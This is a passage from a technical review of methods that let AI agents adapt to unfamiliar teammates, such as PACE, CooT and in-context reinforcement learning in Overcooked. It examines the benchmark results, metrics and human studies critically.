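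Each partner follows hand-written rules. It has one favourite recipe and handles only the ingredients and dishes that fit it. The learner can discover its partner's favourite recipe by crossing into the lower room to watch, but doing so earns no points directly.

Ma and colleagues trained their learner with 18 partners and tested it with 9 others. It had five episodes with each partner, each lasting a few dozen steps.

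| Agent | Average success rate over five episodes |
|---|---|
| PACE | 0.553 |
| PACE without the exploration reward | 0.173 |
| PACE without the reward or the identifier | 0.143 |
| Recurrent network with memory of earlier episodes | 0.111 |
| Four earlier methods that model the partner | 0.054 to 0.100 |

A cook that always made the same dish would succeed with about one partner in nine, a success rate of 0.11. The baselines did no better, even though some of them could remember earlier episodes. One baseline, GSCU, can fall back on a cautious general policy while its estimate of the partner is uncertain. That policy rarely served the partner's preferred dish, so the partner stood still most of the time and gave GSCU little to learn from.

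Removing the exploration reward while keeping the identifier cut the success rate by more than two thirds. Without the reward, the trained agent never visited the lower room, while the full agent went there about once in each set of five episodes. The identifier alone added only 0.03 to the success rate, presumably because practice at recognising partners helps little if the learner never sees what distinguishes them.

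PACE still did much worse than responses designed separately for each test partner, which succeeded every time. Time spent probing can't explain the whole gap, since a learner that failed throughout its first episode and then always succeeded would average 0.8.

### Paying to see an opponent's card

Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, shows more directly that learning about an opponent can reduce reward at first. The players see each other's cards only at a showdown, when neither has folded. Ma and colleagues gave the learner 100 games against each of ten new opponents. In the first ten games, PACE played more aggressively and reached a showdown about 64% of the time, compared with a steady 60% for one of the baselines. It lost some reward early on but averaged 0.047 per game over all 100, compared with 0.027 for the best baseline and 0.077 for the best responses.

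Ma and colleagues also used this game to test the effect of the budget by training separate agents for 20, 50, 100 and 150 games. The agent trained for 20 games did best over the first 20. Over 150 games it averaged 0.046, while those trained for 100 or 150 averaged 0.053. The differences are small, but as in the worked example, agents trained for a long budget give up some early reward for a better average later.

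### How new the partners were

The test partners in the kitchen were new policies, but they came from the same generator as the training partners. Each had one of the same nine favourite recipes and its own settings for preferred walking direction and how often it acted at random. Ma and colleagues also trained PACE on pools with fewer recipes, keeping 18 partners in each pool and using the same test partners.

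| Recipes in the training pool | Share of the nine recipes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.392 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.486 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.553 |

The success rate never exceeds the share of recipes included in training. If the test partners' preferences were spread evenly, PACE could have achieved all these results without succeeding with an unfamiliar preference. It learned to find out which of several known preferences a partner had, which is close to choosing from a list of types. PACE added the ability to actively collect evidence for that choice.

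The identifier also depends on a labelled pool, and training on those labels can reward the learner for making the wrong distinctions. With 18 training partners and nine recipes, some partners must share a favourite dish and differ only in their movements. The exploration reward still rewards the learner for telling them apart, although the same dish suits both. Ni and colleagues avoid this problem in TBS by grouping partners according to who plays well with whom. In PACE, c decays, which at least removes the incentive before training ends.

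Ma and colleagues argue that their hand-written partners are more human-like than self-play agents, which may use only one particular counter for no good reason. Their main experiments included no people, but a small study in the appendix paired 10 people with PACE and with LIAMX, a baseline, for 54 trials of five episodes each. PACE succeeded 50% of the time and LIAMX 7%, similar to their results with the hand-written partners. The results are encouraging, but a study of 10 people in one kitchen can't show how well PACE handles the variety of human play.

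PACE did worse in other researchers' versions of Overcooked. In the single-episode test in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, even a plain best response to the training pool scored 344 points, slightly more than PACE. *CooT* added PACE's identifier and exploration reward to another learner and gave it 50 episodes. Its scores stayed mostly flat, and in a kitchen with several recipes they could fall below those of an agent that doesn't adapt.

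One likely reason is that the cooks in these versions can see the whole kitchen, so a reward for seeking out an informative view helps less. *CooT* also rebuilt the method on a different encoder, which may have hurt its performance. The strongest evidence for PACE therefore comes from tasks where a specific action reveals something the learner couldn't otherwise see. Other tests, covered later, involve a larger group of human players and partners that change without warning.

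### Choosing probes during play

PACE learns its probes in training, and the trained agent does not calculate how useful a probe would be. An older approach in robotics does this calculation during the interaction. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a robot that chooses actions partly for what they will reveal about a person's goals, and weighs that information against the reward it currently expects.

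Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, make the search for information more specific. Their robot looks for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. For each candidate goal i, it has a set of plausible ways to pursue that goal, and averages them into a distribution πᵢ over the person's next action. It then scores a situation s by the total disagreement between pairs of goals,

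M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs and D measures the distance between two distributions.

Suppose a person is making either pancakes or muffins. Both start with mixing batter, so during that step the distributions agree and M is zero. When the batter is ready, pancakes need a frying pan and muffins need a muffin tin. If D is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, then M is now 1 and the person's next move reveals which they are making. A robot that helps with the batter makes this happen sooner while doing useful work, so the probe uses up much less than a whole episode.

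The robot plans several steps ahead, balancing progress on the task against gaining information, and updates its belief about the person's goal by Bayes' rule after each human action. In a shared cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, and in a game of hide-and-seek, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the baselines. Ghose and colleagues also compared it with a method that maximises information gain, which led the robot to take many wrong actions because it gave too little weight to whether they helped with the person's actual goal. Their robot still needs a list of possible goals and assumes that the person's goal doesn't change.

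*ReCollab* (2025) uses a much simpler schedule in Overcooked. For the first 20 of 400 steps, its agent plays the best response to a default teammate. A language model then infers the teammate's type from a description of those steps, and the agent commits to a response for the rest of the episode. This limits the time spent identifying the teammate to 5% of the episode, but the agent doesn't choose its opening moves to reveal differences between teammates. If all types act alike during those 20 steps, the language model can't tell them apart.

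Unlike PACE, the agent in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) still receives a reward for information while it plays. It plays social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted to exploit the other, and counts how often the game has moved from one situation to another. After cooperation breaks down, the agent is in situations it has rarely seen, where it has more to learn from cooperating. The information reward leads it to test whether the other player will reciprocate, which can restore cooperation. The agent learns about the other player's responses directly and needs no labelled pool of partners.

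### Do language models probe?

Language models can reason about the value of information without special training, but they don't always act on that reasoning. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly hand arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Over 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one. Adding a rule that gives a bonus to agents the model knows less about improved both exploration and results. Telling the models to balance exploration against immediate success often worked worse than choosing at random. The experiment tests choosing a partner, which is easier than learning to play with a given one.

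Newer models vary widely. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners over three decisions. The instructions state all the probabilities and costs, so the best choice at each point is known exactly. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice has a higher immediate cost but provides information that reduces later costs by more. In one of them, the model plans a route with two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one shows whether that adviser was right. Over all three decisions, the expected cost is 8.681 if the model starts with one adviser and 9.282 if it starts with both, so starting with one adds 0.023 to the immediate cost but lowers the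 total by 0.601.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the far-sighted choice in all 15 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 12, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 9, Qwen3.8 27B in 3, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

Sonnet's low score didn't come from a general reluctance to pay for information. In 32 other scenarios where testing a partner wasn't worth the price, it bought a test in 29. For seven of the 15 scenarios, Chu and Huang also created a matching version that offered an explicit audit of the partner, and Sonnet bought the audit every time. In the original versions, it could have learned about the partner by dividing the work differently, but it always took the option that was cheapest at the time.

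## Reading past episodes as context

PACE compresses everything the learner has seen of a partner into one averaged vector. A learner can instead keep the record of past episodes and reread it before every move. Its weights stay fixed, but it plays its fifth episode differently from its first because its input includes the four earlier episodes with this partner. Researchers call this in-context adaptation. A language model does something similar when it learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

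The network is usually a transformer, which processes each position in a sequence by averaging information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Training determines what counts as relevant, so the network can respond to a new sequence without changing its parameters.

### Two ways to train the model

The transformer has to learn beforehand how past episodes should affect its next action. The two standard training methods teach it to predict actions in recorded data, whereas PACE learns by trial and error. Both standard methods come from single-agent problems, where the task is unknown rather than the partner.

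Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded a reinforcement learning algorithm in the process of learning. They ran it from scratch on many tasks and saved each whole history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last. A transformer then learned to predict every action from what came before it, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

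The sums run over tasks n and timesteps t, h is the history of observations, actions and rewards, and o is the current observation. The recorded algorithm improves with practice, so a model that predicts the algorithm's next actions well must predict slightly better play than the history contains. On a new task, the model can therefore keep improving on the earlier play in its own history.

In one test, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, but the model still learned to play almost optimally on mostly new combinations. The same network trained only on expert play failed to learn in most environments, since those records contain no improvement to imitate. Near-optimal results required a context spanning two to four episodes.

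Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the best action directly. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer has three parts: a set of recorded interactions D from one task, a query state s, and the best action a* in that state. The loss is

L(θ) = −Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ contains the first j recorded steps. The interactions can come from random play, because the model never has to copy them. But the designer needs a good solution to every training task to supply the target actions. Algorithm Distillation needs no such solutions, only complete learning histories in their original order.

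The difference matters when episodes are scarce. Algorithm Distillation imitates a gradual learning process, although Laskin and colleagues sped it up by keeping only every tenth episode of a history. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to predict the best action from the start of a task, and it solved new tasks faster on average than Algorithm Distillation in a dark room with a hidden goal.

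In the three-block game, training would lead the model to the elimination strategy, because the most accurate predictions are exactly the learner's beliefs about its partner's block. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that, under idealised assumptions, their model behaves like posterior sampling, a method that draws one possible task from the current belief and plays the best policy for it. The model does this without an explicit list of tasks or a separate calculation of the belief.

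However, posterior sampling takes only actions that would be best in some possible task, which rules out actions that are useful only for gathering information. In PACE's kitchen, a cook who already knew the partner's favourite recipe would have no reason to visit the lower room and watch. The visit would never appear as a target action, so this training would not teach a model to make it.

### Advice from the partner's original teammate

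Zhu and colleagues adapted this kind of training to teams in Multi-Expert Distillation. They start with pairs of agents that trained together, (π₁, π₂). Since π₁ learned to play with π₂, it can serve as an expert on that partner. A transformer π_M then takes the place of π₁ and plays several consecutive episodes with π₂. At every step, the method records the action a′ that π₁ would have chosen, and trains the transformer to minimise

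L = −Σₜ log π_M(a′ₜ | h₍<t₎, oₜ).

The history h contains the transformer's own moves, including its mistakes, and the expert supplies only the target. The model therefore trains on the kind of history it will receive at test time.

Besides the three-block game, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a task in which two agents move a box to one of eight exits, and on a version of Overcooked with six recipes. The method needed far fewer training steps than three baselines that learned by trial and error. In Overcooked, its score was about the same as theirs in the first episode and rose sharply in the second. The results for these two larger tasks cover only two episodes, so they don't show how far the improvement would continue.

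The expert's advice may also be unreliable in some situations, because π₁ was trained only on the positions that it and π₂ tended to reach. If the transformer makes a mistake, it can lead the pair to positions outside that set, where π₁ may also choose poor actions.

### Partners with hidden preferences

*CooT*, short for Coordination Transformers, applies the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to a pool of partners, treating each partner as a separate task. A first version appeared in 2025 and the final version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

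Its partners come from Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* after finding a gap in ordinary partner pools. In one kitchen, customers wanted onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes were further away, and every self-play agent cooked only onion soup. A learner trained with these agents ignored a partner who fetched tomatoes and spoiled the partner's soups by adding onions.

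HSP therefore gives each training partner a hidden reward,

R_w = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂).

The vector φ records which events happen at a given step, such as picking up a dish, and the random weights w set how much each event adds to or subtracts from the partner's hidden reward. The partner trains to maximise this reward. Its teammate trains alongside it to maximise the ordinary score, and so becomes an approximate best response to that partner.

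*CooT* uses 36 such pairs. For each, it assembles 125 contexts of five recorded episodes and matches every context with 70 query states. The target is the best response's action in the query state. This gives 36 × 125 × 70 = 315,000 examples, each with a context C, a state s and a target action â. The loss is −log p(â | s, C). The query states are drawn separately from the context, so the model can't succeed just by continuing the recorded episode.

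At test time, the context starts with five empty slots, so during the first episode the agent can draw only on what has happened so far in that episode. After each episode, its states, the agent's actions and the rewards fill one slot. Once all five are full, each new episode replaces the oldest.

*CooT*'s training contexts show an agent that already knew how to play with the partner, unlike those in Multi-Expert Distillation. *CooT* cites Lee and colleagues' theory to explain why its agent should keep improving from episode to episode, but their proof doesn't cover this kind of training data. The proof requires that the recorded actions depend only on what the acting agent had observed, not on inside knowledge of the task.

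In the three-block game, if every training context shows an expert choosing the right block, a model can predict perfectly by repeating the action in its context. In a real test, it would repeat a wrong first guess forever. Overcooked records contain much more information about the partner, and the CooT agent does improve in practice, but its own early mistakes could still mislead it.

### Results in five kitchens

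*CooT* reports both the average score and best-response proximity, a measure from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination. For a learner π and test partners πⱼ, it is the average of the ratios

J(π, πⱼ) / J(BRⱼ, πⱼ),

where BRⱼ is an agent trained as a best response to partner j. A score of 40 counts as 0.5 with a partner whose best response scores 80, but as 0.2 with one whose best response scores 200. This stops partners with high scores from dominating the result. A value of 1 means that the learner matched the trained best responses, which are themselves only approximations. Wang and colleagues average the middle half of the ratios to limit the effect of extreme cases. *CooT* leaves out partners whose best response scores zero.

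The agents played 50 episodes of 200 timesteps with each test partner. There were 15 partners in the kitchen with several recipes and 10 in each other kitchen. In the table, "cloning" is a network that imitates the best responses using only the current state. "HSP" is a single policy trained by reinforcement learning with the whole pool. It remembers events only within an episode.

| Layout | Cloning | HSP | PACE | CooT | CooT's best-response proximity |
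|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 38.3 | 0.47 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 46.0 | 0.50 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 0.30 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 134.0 | 124.1 | 129.5 | 0.62 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 101.9 | 0.96 |
| Average | 50.8 | 56.2 | 36.0 | 68.8 | 0.57 |

CooT had the highest average score, but HSP scored slightly higher in Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, by margins within the variation between training runs. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can work mostly alone, so there is less to learn about the partner.

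The average also overstates how much the context helps. CooT leads HSP by 12.6 points overall, and about three quarters of that lead comes from one kitchen, Bothway Coordination. Cloning, which has no memory, scored only three points less than CooT there, so HSP can't be struggling in that kitchen mainly because it lacks information about the partner.

The kitchen with several recipes provides better evidence, partly because earlier episodes should reveal which recipes a partner prefers. CooT scored 46.0 there, compared with 9.0 for cloning and 22.0 for cloning with a memory of the current episode. It still reached only half the score of the trained best responses.

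### How scores change from episode to episode

*CooT* gives scores for the first episode and averages for the first five and first ten in two kitchens. The averages for the later episodes follow from these:

| Layout | Episode 1 | Episodes 2–5 | Episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 29.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.3 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

In Coordination Ring, the score rises by about 12 points after the first episode and then levels off. In Counter Circuit, the score shows no clear rise within ten episodes, given that scores varied by several points between training runs. The agent averaged 28.3 over 50 episodes there, so any substantial improvement came later.

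Part of the early rise might come from having a full context, whatever it contains, because the training examples used contexts of five episodes. This could be tested directly by filling the context with episodes from a different partner and checking whether the first-episode score still improved.

In Coordination Ring, the agent's score also varied with the number of episodes in the context, from 33.9 with one episode to 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. *CooT* attributes the drop at seven to outdated information. But the test partners never changed their policies, so the older episodes were outdated only in showing how the agent itself used to play. The drop is also about as large as the differences between training runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

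Another experiment shuffled the training contexts. Shuffling individual timesteps reduced the score from 37.5 to 29.4, while shuffling blocks of 20 consecutive steps gave 38.3. This is probably because the context records the agent's actions but not the partner's, so the model can infer what the partner did only by comparing one state with the next. Shuffling single steps removes that information. The original Decision-Pretrained Transformer stores the next state with every action, so shuffling its records harms performance less.

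The agent also needs a sizeable training pool. Reducing the pool from 36 partners to 12 lowered the Coordination Ring score from 38.3 to 29.1. Keeping all 36 but cutting the recorded episodes from 250 to 150 per partner lowered the score to 27.4.

### Fine-tuning, other memory methods and football

One baseline continued training the HSP agent during its 50 episodes with each partner. It averaged 56.3 overall, compared with 56.2 without the extra training. In a separate test of learning rates, the three lowest rates averaged between 28 and 30, and a higher one reduced the average to 22. As in Hanabi, fine-tuning was either too weak to help or strong enough to lower scores.

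The comparison with other ways of using past episodes is less convincing. *CooT* gave HSP a second network that compresses recent episodes into a vector, much as PACE does. This reduced HSP's overall average from 56.2 to 40.2. The researchers tried six other settings in Coordination Ring, and the best raised the score from 29.8 to 37.9. But the same setting cut the score from 30.2 to 5.7 in the kitchen with several recipes.

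An agent that gets worse when it receives more information has probably trained badly. *CooT* suggests this too, noting that the compressed vectors can destabilise training. Its version of PACE builds on the same weakened agent. PLASTIC, which chooses from a library of prepared responses, scored 19.4 in Coordination Ring, lower than cloning. CooT beat these implementations, but the results don't show whether reading whole episodes is better than using a well-trained summary or a good list of partner types.

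*CooT* also tested its agent in Google Research Football, a football simulation, where three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper. The agent controlled one attacker, and ten unfamiliar pairs of partners controlled the other two.

| Agent | Goals per 200 timesteps |
|---|---|
| CooT | 2.50 ± 0.59 |
| Cloning | 1.97 ± 0.29 |
| HSP, fine-tuned | 1.52 ± 0.37 |
| HSP | 1.46 ± 0.31 |

CooT had the best average, but its range overlaps with cloning's, and each method had only three training runs. Cloning, which has no memory, again beat HSP, which suggests that much of CooT's advantage over HSP came from imitating good players.

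### Playing with people

The final version of *CooT* includes a study in which 36 people each played eight episodes of Coordination Ring with each of four agents. The fourth agent, MEP, is similar to HSP but varies its training partners by rewarding randomness across the pool.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
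| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Cloning | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT came first on every measure, and half the participants preferred it. But higher scores did not always come with higher ratings. Teams with the cloning agent scored about ten points more than teams with HSP, yet participants rated HSP higher for collaboration and adaptivity. CooT was designed to be adaptive, but its lead over MEP in adaptivity was small.

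The earlier version of the paper reported a study with 12 people, who played ten episodes with each agent. Their individual ratings for adaptivity average 3.8 for HSP, 3.6 for cloning and 3.3 for both CooT and MEP. Twelve people are too few to rank the agents. But the cloning agent's average was higher than CooT's and MEP's even though it can't adapt from one episode to the next, so a high rating for adaptivity is weak evidence that an agent adapts.

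Comments from the larger study also suggest this. Nine people described CooT as adapting, more than for any other agent, and one wrote that it blocked them at first but then improved. But three people said similar things about the cloning agent, including one who wrote that it "learns very fast". People also get better over eight episodes and may credit the agent with their own improvement, and the average scores can't separate the person's improvement from the agent's.

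In the same kitchen, HSP scored highest of these four agents with the programmed partners but lowest with people. Wang and colleagues had found much closer agreement between scores with generated partners and scores with people. When they ranked five zero-shot methods by each score, the rank correlation was 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 1.00 in Counter Circuit.

### How unfamiliar the test partners were

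CooT's test partners were new policies generated by the same process as its training partners. Wang and colleagues warn that using one method to generate both training and test partners makes an evaluation less reliable, because they are likely to be similar.

*CooT* checks in two ways whether its test partners differ from its training partners. The best responses from training scored low when paired with the test partners, so memorising those responses would not be enough. Across 10,000 randomly chosen states, the training partners' action probabilities also differed from the test partners' slightly more than a random policy's did (an average divergence of 0.33, compared with 0.30).

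Both checks show that the two groups choose different moves, but not that they have different kinds of preference. Two partners who both dislike handling dishes can still take different routes round the kitchen. In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, such small differences in movement were enough to make pairs fail.

Yu and colleagues proved that any fixed way of playing could result from some hidden reward. But in practice, their method covers only preferences over events the designer has listed, and CooT's training and test partners were both built from such lists. The agent may therefore have learned to recognise new combinations of familiar preferences, which would be useful but easier than adapting to a partner with a different kind of strategy. When other researchers trained similar models with learned partners and tested them with hand-written ones, the models struggled to adapt.

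## A large test in which in-context adaptation did not appear

Jing and colleagues tested both training methods from the last section, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, with kinds of partners that were not in the training data. They used their own benchmark, ICRL4AHT (in-context reinforcement learning for ad hoc teamwork), which they presented at ICML in 2026. Neither model clearly improved with practice, and on average both scored about as well as an agent that chose its actions at random.

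### How the benchmark works

The kitchens come from OvercookedV2, the version of the game with restricted views. Each cook sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. At any time, the order is for one of two soups. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some layouts, the cooks must press a button to see the order, and they lose 5 points for doing so.

For each of six layouts, Jing and colleagues used four reinforcement learning methods designed to produce varied teammates to assemble 80 training partners. They trained a new agent from scratch with each partner and recorded its progress in 1,024 parallel copies of the game. Each recording covers 146 episodes but keeps only the first 100 of each episode's 400 steps. This gave about 1.2 billion steps per layout, which the researchers cut to about 150 million by keeping the one-eighth of recordings that best combined a high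 final score with a large improvement. By the end of training, the agents earned about 40 points, the value of two soups, in the recorded part of an episode.

The test partners are hand-written programs in four families, with five versions of each. Jing and colleagues order them by how much they can do alone, starting with the least capable:

- Recipe-aware partners look up the order and try to follow it, but they may idle or fetch the wrong ingredient.
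- Territory partners keep to one part of the kitchen. The designer can also set them to block narrow passages, hoard items or hardly move.
- Assembly-line partners fetch ingredients, serve soup, or switch between the two jobs.
- Utility-greedy partners take on whichever of eight tasks currently looks most valuable.

The learner plays 100 episodes with each partner, whose policy stays fixed. The benchmark also has a second track with unfamiliar layouts.

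### Scores close to random play

In familiar layouts, Algorithm Distillation (AD) averaged 8.1 points per episode, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) and random play both averaged 7.4. Almost all the adaptation curves were flat. The averages combine very different results. Demo Wide and Test Wide in the table are two of the six layouts.

| Partner family | Other four layouts, AD and DPT | Other four layouts, random play | Demo Wide, AD | Demo Wide, DPT | Test Wide, AD | Test Wide, DPT |
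|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | 0 | −4.6 to 0 | −3.2 | 1.0 | −18.0 | −23.4 |
| Territory | 0 | −5.0 to 0 | 3.5 | 9.4 | −3.6 | −11.1 |
| Assembly-line | 9.8 to 12 | 5.1 to 10.9 | 10.9 | 14.8 | −3.5 | −19.8 |
| Utility-greedy | 40 | 35.2 to 40 | 10.8 | 11.5 | −6.3 | −9.3 |

Random play scored 0 with every family on Test Wide and at most 0.8 on Demo Wide.

The worst results came from Test Wide with recipe-aware partners, where the models scored −18.0 and −23.4. Jing and colleagues infer that the models interfered with their partners. A simpler possibility is that the teams delivered the wrong kind of soup. A team can lose 20 points only if it delivers something, and random play scores 0 there because its teams deliver nothing.

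Test Wide is one of the two "test-time protocol" layouts that Gessler and colleagues designed. Its pots are at the top of the kitchen and its recipe displays are near the bottom, so a cook at the pots may not know the order. If a team always makes the same soup, half the time it matches the first order, earns 20 points, and the game draws a new order at random. Otherwise the team loses 20 points and the order stays the same, so it loses another 20 with every further delivery. On average, this team scores −10 points in an episode with two deliveries and −25 in one with three, which is worse than the zero it would score by delivering nothing. A team that switched soups after each penalty would average +10 over two deliveries.

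Algorithm Distillation scored below random play in five of the 24 combinations of layout and partner family, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer did so in four. Eight of these nine results came from Test Wide. Without that layout, Algorithm Distillation would average 11.3 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 12.0, compared with 8.9 for random play.

### How much room there was to improve

With utility-greedy partners, both models scored exactly 40 on four layouts. Random play scored between 35 and 40, so these partners do nearly all the work. If 40 is the most a team can earn in an episode, as it appears to be, the learner has nothing to gain from adapting to them.

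The zeros with recipe-aware and territory partners are harder to interpret. The models may have failed where a skilled agent could have delivered a soup or two, or a partner that hoards ingredients may have made success impossible. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork whose code Jing and colleagues partly reuse, warns that a low score can reflect either a poor agent or a weak teammate. It therefore scores agents by best-response proximity, as *CooT* does. Jing and colleagues report no best-response ceiling for any of their hand-written partners, in the main paper or the appendices.

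A partner's ceiling may be zero. In *CooT*, the best responses to three of the 55 Overcooked test partners scored nothing, even though those partners were trained agents. Estimated ceilings can also easily be too low. *JaxAHT* estimated them by training a new agent with each test partner, but agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher. It then raised the ceilings to the best score that any agent had reached. That correction wouldn't show whether a higher score was possible where ICRL4AHT reports zeros, because none of the agents tested there succeeded with those partners.

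On the four layouts outside Demo Wide and Test Wide, the partner may have earned all the points while the learner kept out of its way. A learner that never made a delivery or pressed the button would score 0 with a partner that delivers nothing, and 40 with one that delivers two soups on its own. The two models' scores were also within 0.2 points of each other in all 16 combinations, despite their different training. An agent that stands still would be a better baseline than random play, which can block its partner and lose points by pressing the button.

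Demo Wide is a more informative test. Random play earned almost nothing there, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer earned up to 14.8, so the learner's actions clearly affected the score. Although the scores were well below 40, they didn't rise over 100 episodes.

The strongest evidence for Jing and colleagues' conclusion is in an appendix, where they tested the models with held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning. Agents trained with partners of this kind had reached about 40 points, so good teamwork with them was generally possible. The models did moderately better with these partners than with the hand-written ones, but still didn't improve much over time. The lack of adaptation therefore can't be entirely due to partners that were impossible to work well with or to an unfamiliar style of play.

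### Adaptation gain

To put a number on improvement, Jing and colleagues define the adaptation gain as

Δ = (average score in the last 20 episodes) − (average score in the first 20 episodes),

with both averages taken from the same run with the same partner. The gains were small on average for every method.

This measure separates improvement from a good start, since a learner that always scores 40 has a gain of zero. A learner that always scores 0 with an impossible partner also has a gain of zero. Half of the 24 combinations had average scores of exactly 0 or 40 for both models, so they add little or nothing to the average gain.

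The measure also misses fast adaptation. Suppose one learner scores 0 in its first episode and 40 in each of the other 99. Its first 20 episodes average 38, so its gain is only 2. A second learner that improves steadily from 0 to 40 over all 100 episodes has a gain of 32, even though the first learner is much better at few-shot coordination.

CooT shows the same problem. In Coordination Ring, nearly all of its early improvement came straight after the first episode. If its score had then stayed level for 100 episodes, its gain would have been less than 1. The small gains in ICRL4AHT are therefore weak evidence about the first few episodes. The episode-by-episode curves are better evidence because they would show a jump after the first episode.

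### What changing the models did

Jing and colleagues tried several fixes, including telling the model which actions its partner had taken and replacing the transformer with a recurrent network.

| Model | Average on Test Wide | Average on Demo Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | −7.9 | 5.5 |
| With the partner's actions | −3.6 | 6.7 |
| With a recurrent memory | −6.5 | 6.0 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | −15.9 | 9.1 |
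| With the partner's actions | −11.8 | 9.4 |

Seeing the partner's actions raised the average in all four comparisons. The largest increase was from −18.0 to −2.2, for Algorithm Distillation with recipe-aware partners on Test Wide. But other families did worse, and the adaptation curves stayed flat. The information may also be of limited use, because knowing that the partner moved left or used an object reveals little if the learner can't see where the partner is standing.

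The default context is 500 steps, or five recorded episodes. Lengthening it to 2,000 steps also raised the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's score on Test Wide from −15.9 to −8.7, while Algorithm Distillation's fell slightly, from −7.9 to −8.8. Contexts of up to 10,000 steps brought only modest further improvement.

The largest models had three times as many layers as the smallest and trained for five times as long. Their scores with new partners were modestly higher, but their curves remained flat. Jing and colleagues also adapted AMAGO, an in-context learning agent trained to earn high rewards rather than to imitate recorded actions. It averaged 8.3, compared with 8.1 for Algorithm Distillation.

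They conclude from these results that current sequence models have a deeper difficulty inferring how a partner plays. The experiments make a simple fix unlikely. But all these models learned from the same recordings, so the data could equally be the cause. AMAGO, for example, normally learns by acting, but here it had to learn from games other agents had played. None of the models could try something during training and see how the partner responded.

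### Why CooT improved and these models did not

CooT builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, yet its scores rose with practice in some kitchens, so sequence models can adapt to partners in at least some settings. The two projects differ in many ways at once:

| | CooT | ICRL4AHT: Algorithm Distillation | ICRL4AHT: Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 36 trained agents | 80 trained agents per layout | The same 80 |
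| Main test partners | Held out from the same kind of pool | Hand-written programs | Hand-written programs |
| View | Whole kitchen | 5 × 5 squares | 5 × 5 squares |
| Action to predict | The best response's | The next one in a recording of an agent learning | The one that agent would choose after training |
| Knowledge of the current episode | Current state and a few recent ones | Up to 500 recent steps | Current view only |
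| Earlier play in the context | Last five episodes, 1,000 steps in all | Whatever fits in the same 500 steps | 500 steps from finished episodes |

The most obvious difference is in the test partners, and it probably explains some of the gap in scores. Jing and colleagues compared the trained and hand-written partners in the same situations and found that the two kinds typically chose different actions more than half the time. CooT's test partners, by contrast, came from the same process as its training partners. The difference in partners can't be the full explanation, though, because the models in ICRL4AHT also failed to improve much with held-out trained partners.

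The restricted view probably hurts the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in particular. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) trained the same two methods on thousands of single-agent tasks in *XLand-100B*, also with a 5 × 5 view. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer showed no in-context learning even on the simplest tasks, which they attribute to its difficulty with hidden information. Those tasks had no partners, so the method's failure in ICRL4AHT may have little to do with teamwork.

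The model setup in ICRL4AHT suggests how this could happen. The target actions come from a recurrent network that can remember an order it saw ten steps ago, but the transformer has to predict those actions from only the current view and finished episodes. If the order is out of sight, the transformer has to guess, and it can't use a penalty from earlier in the same episode to correct the guess. CooT avoids much of this problem because its input includes the whole kitchen and a few recent states. Neither paper measures how much this difference in design affects the scores.

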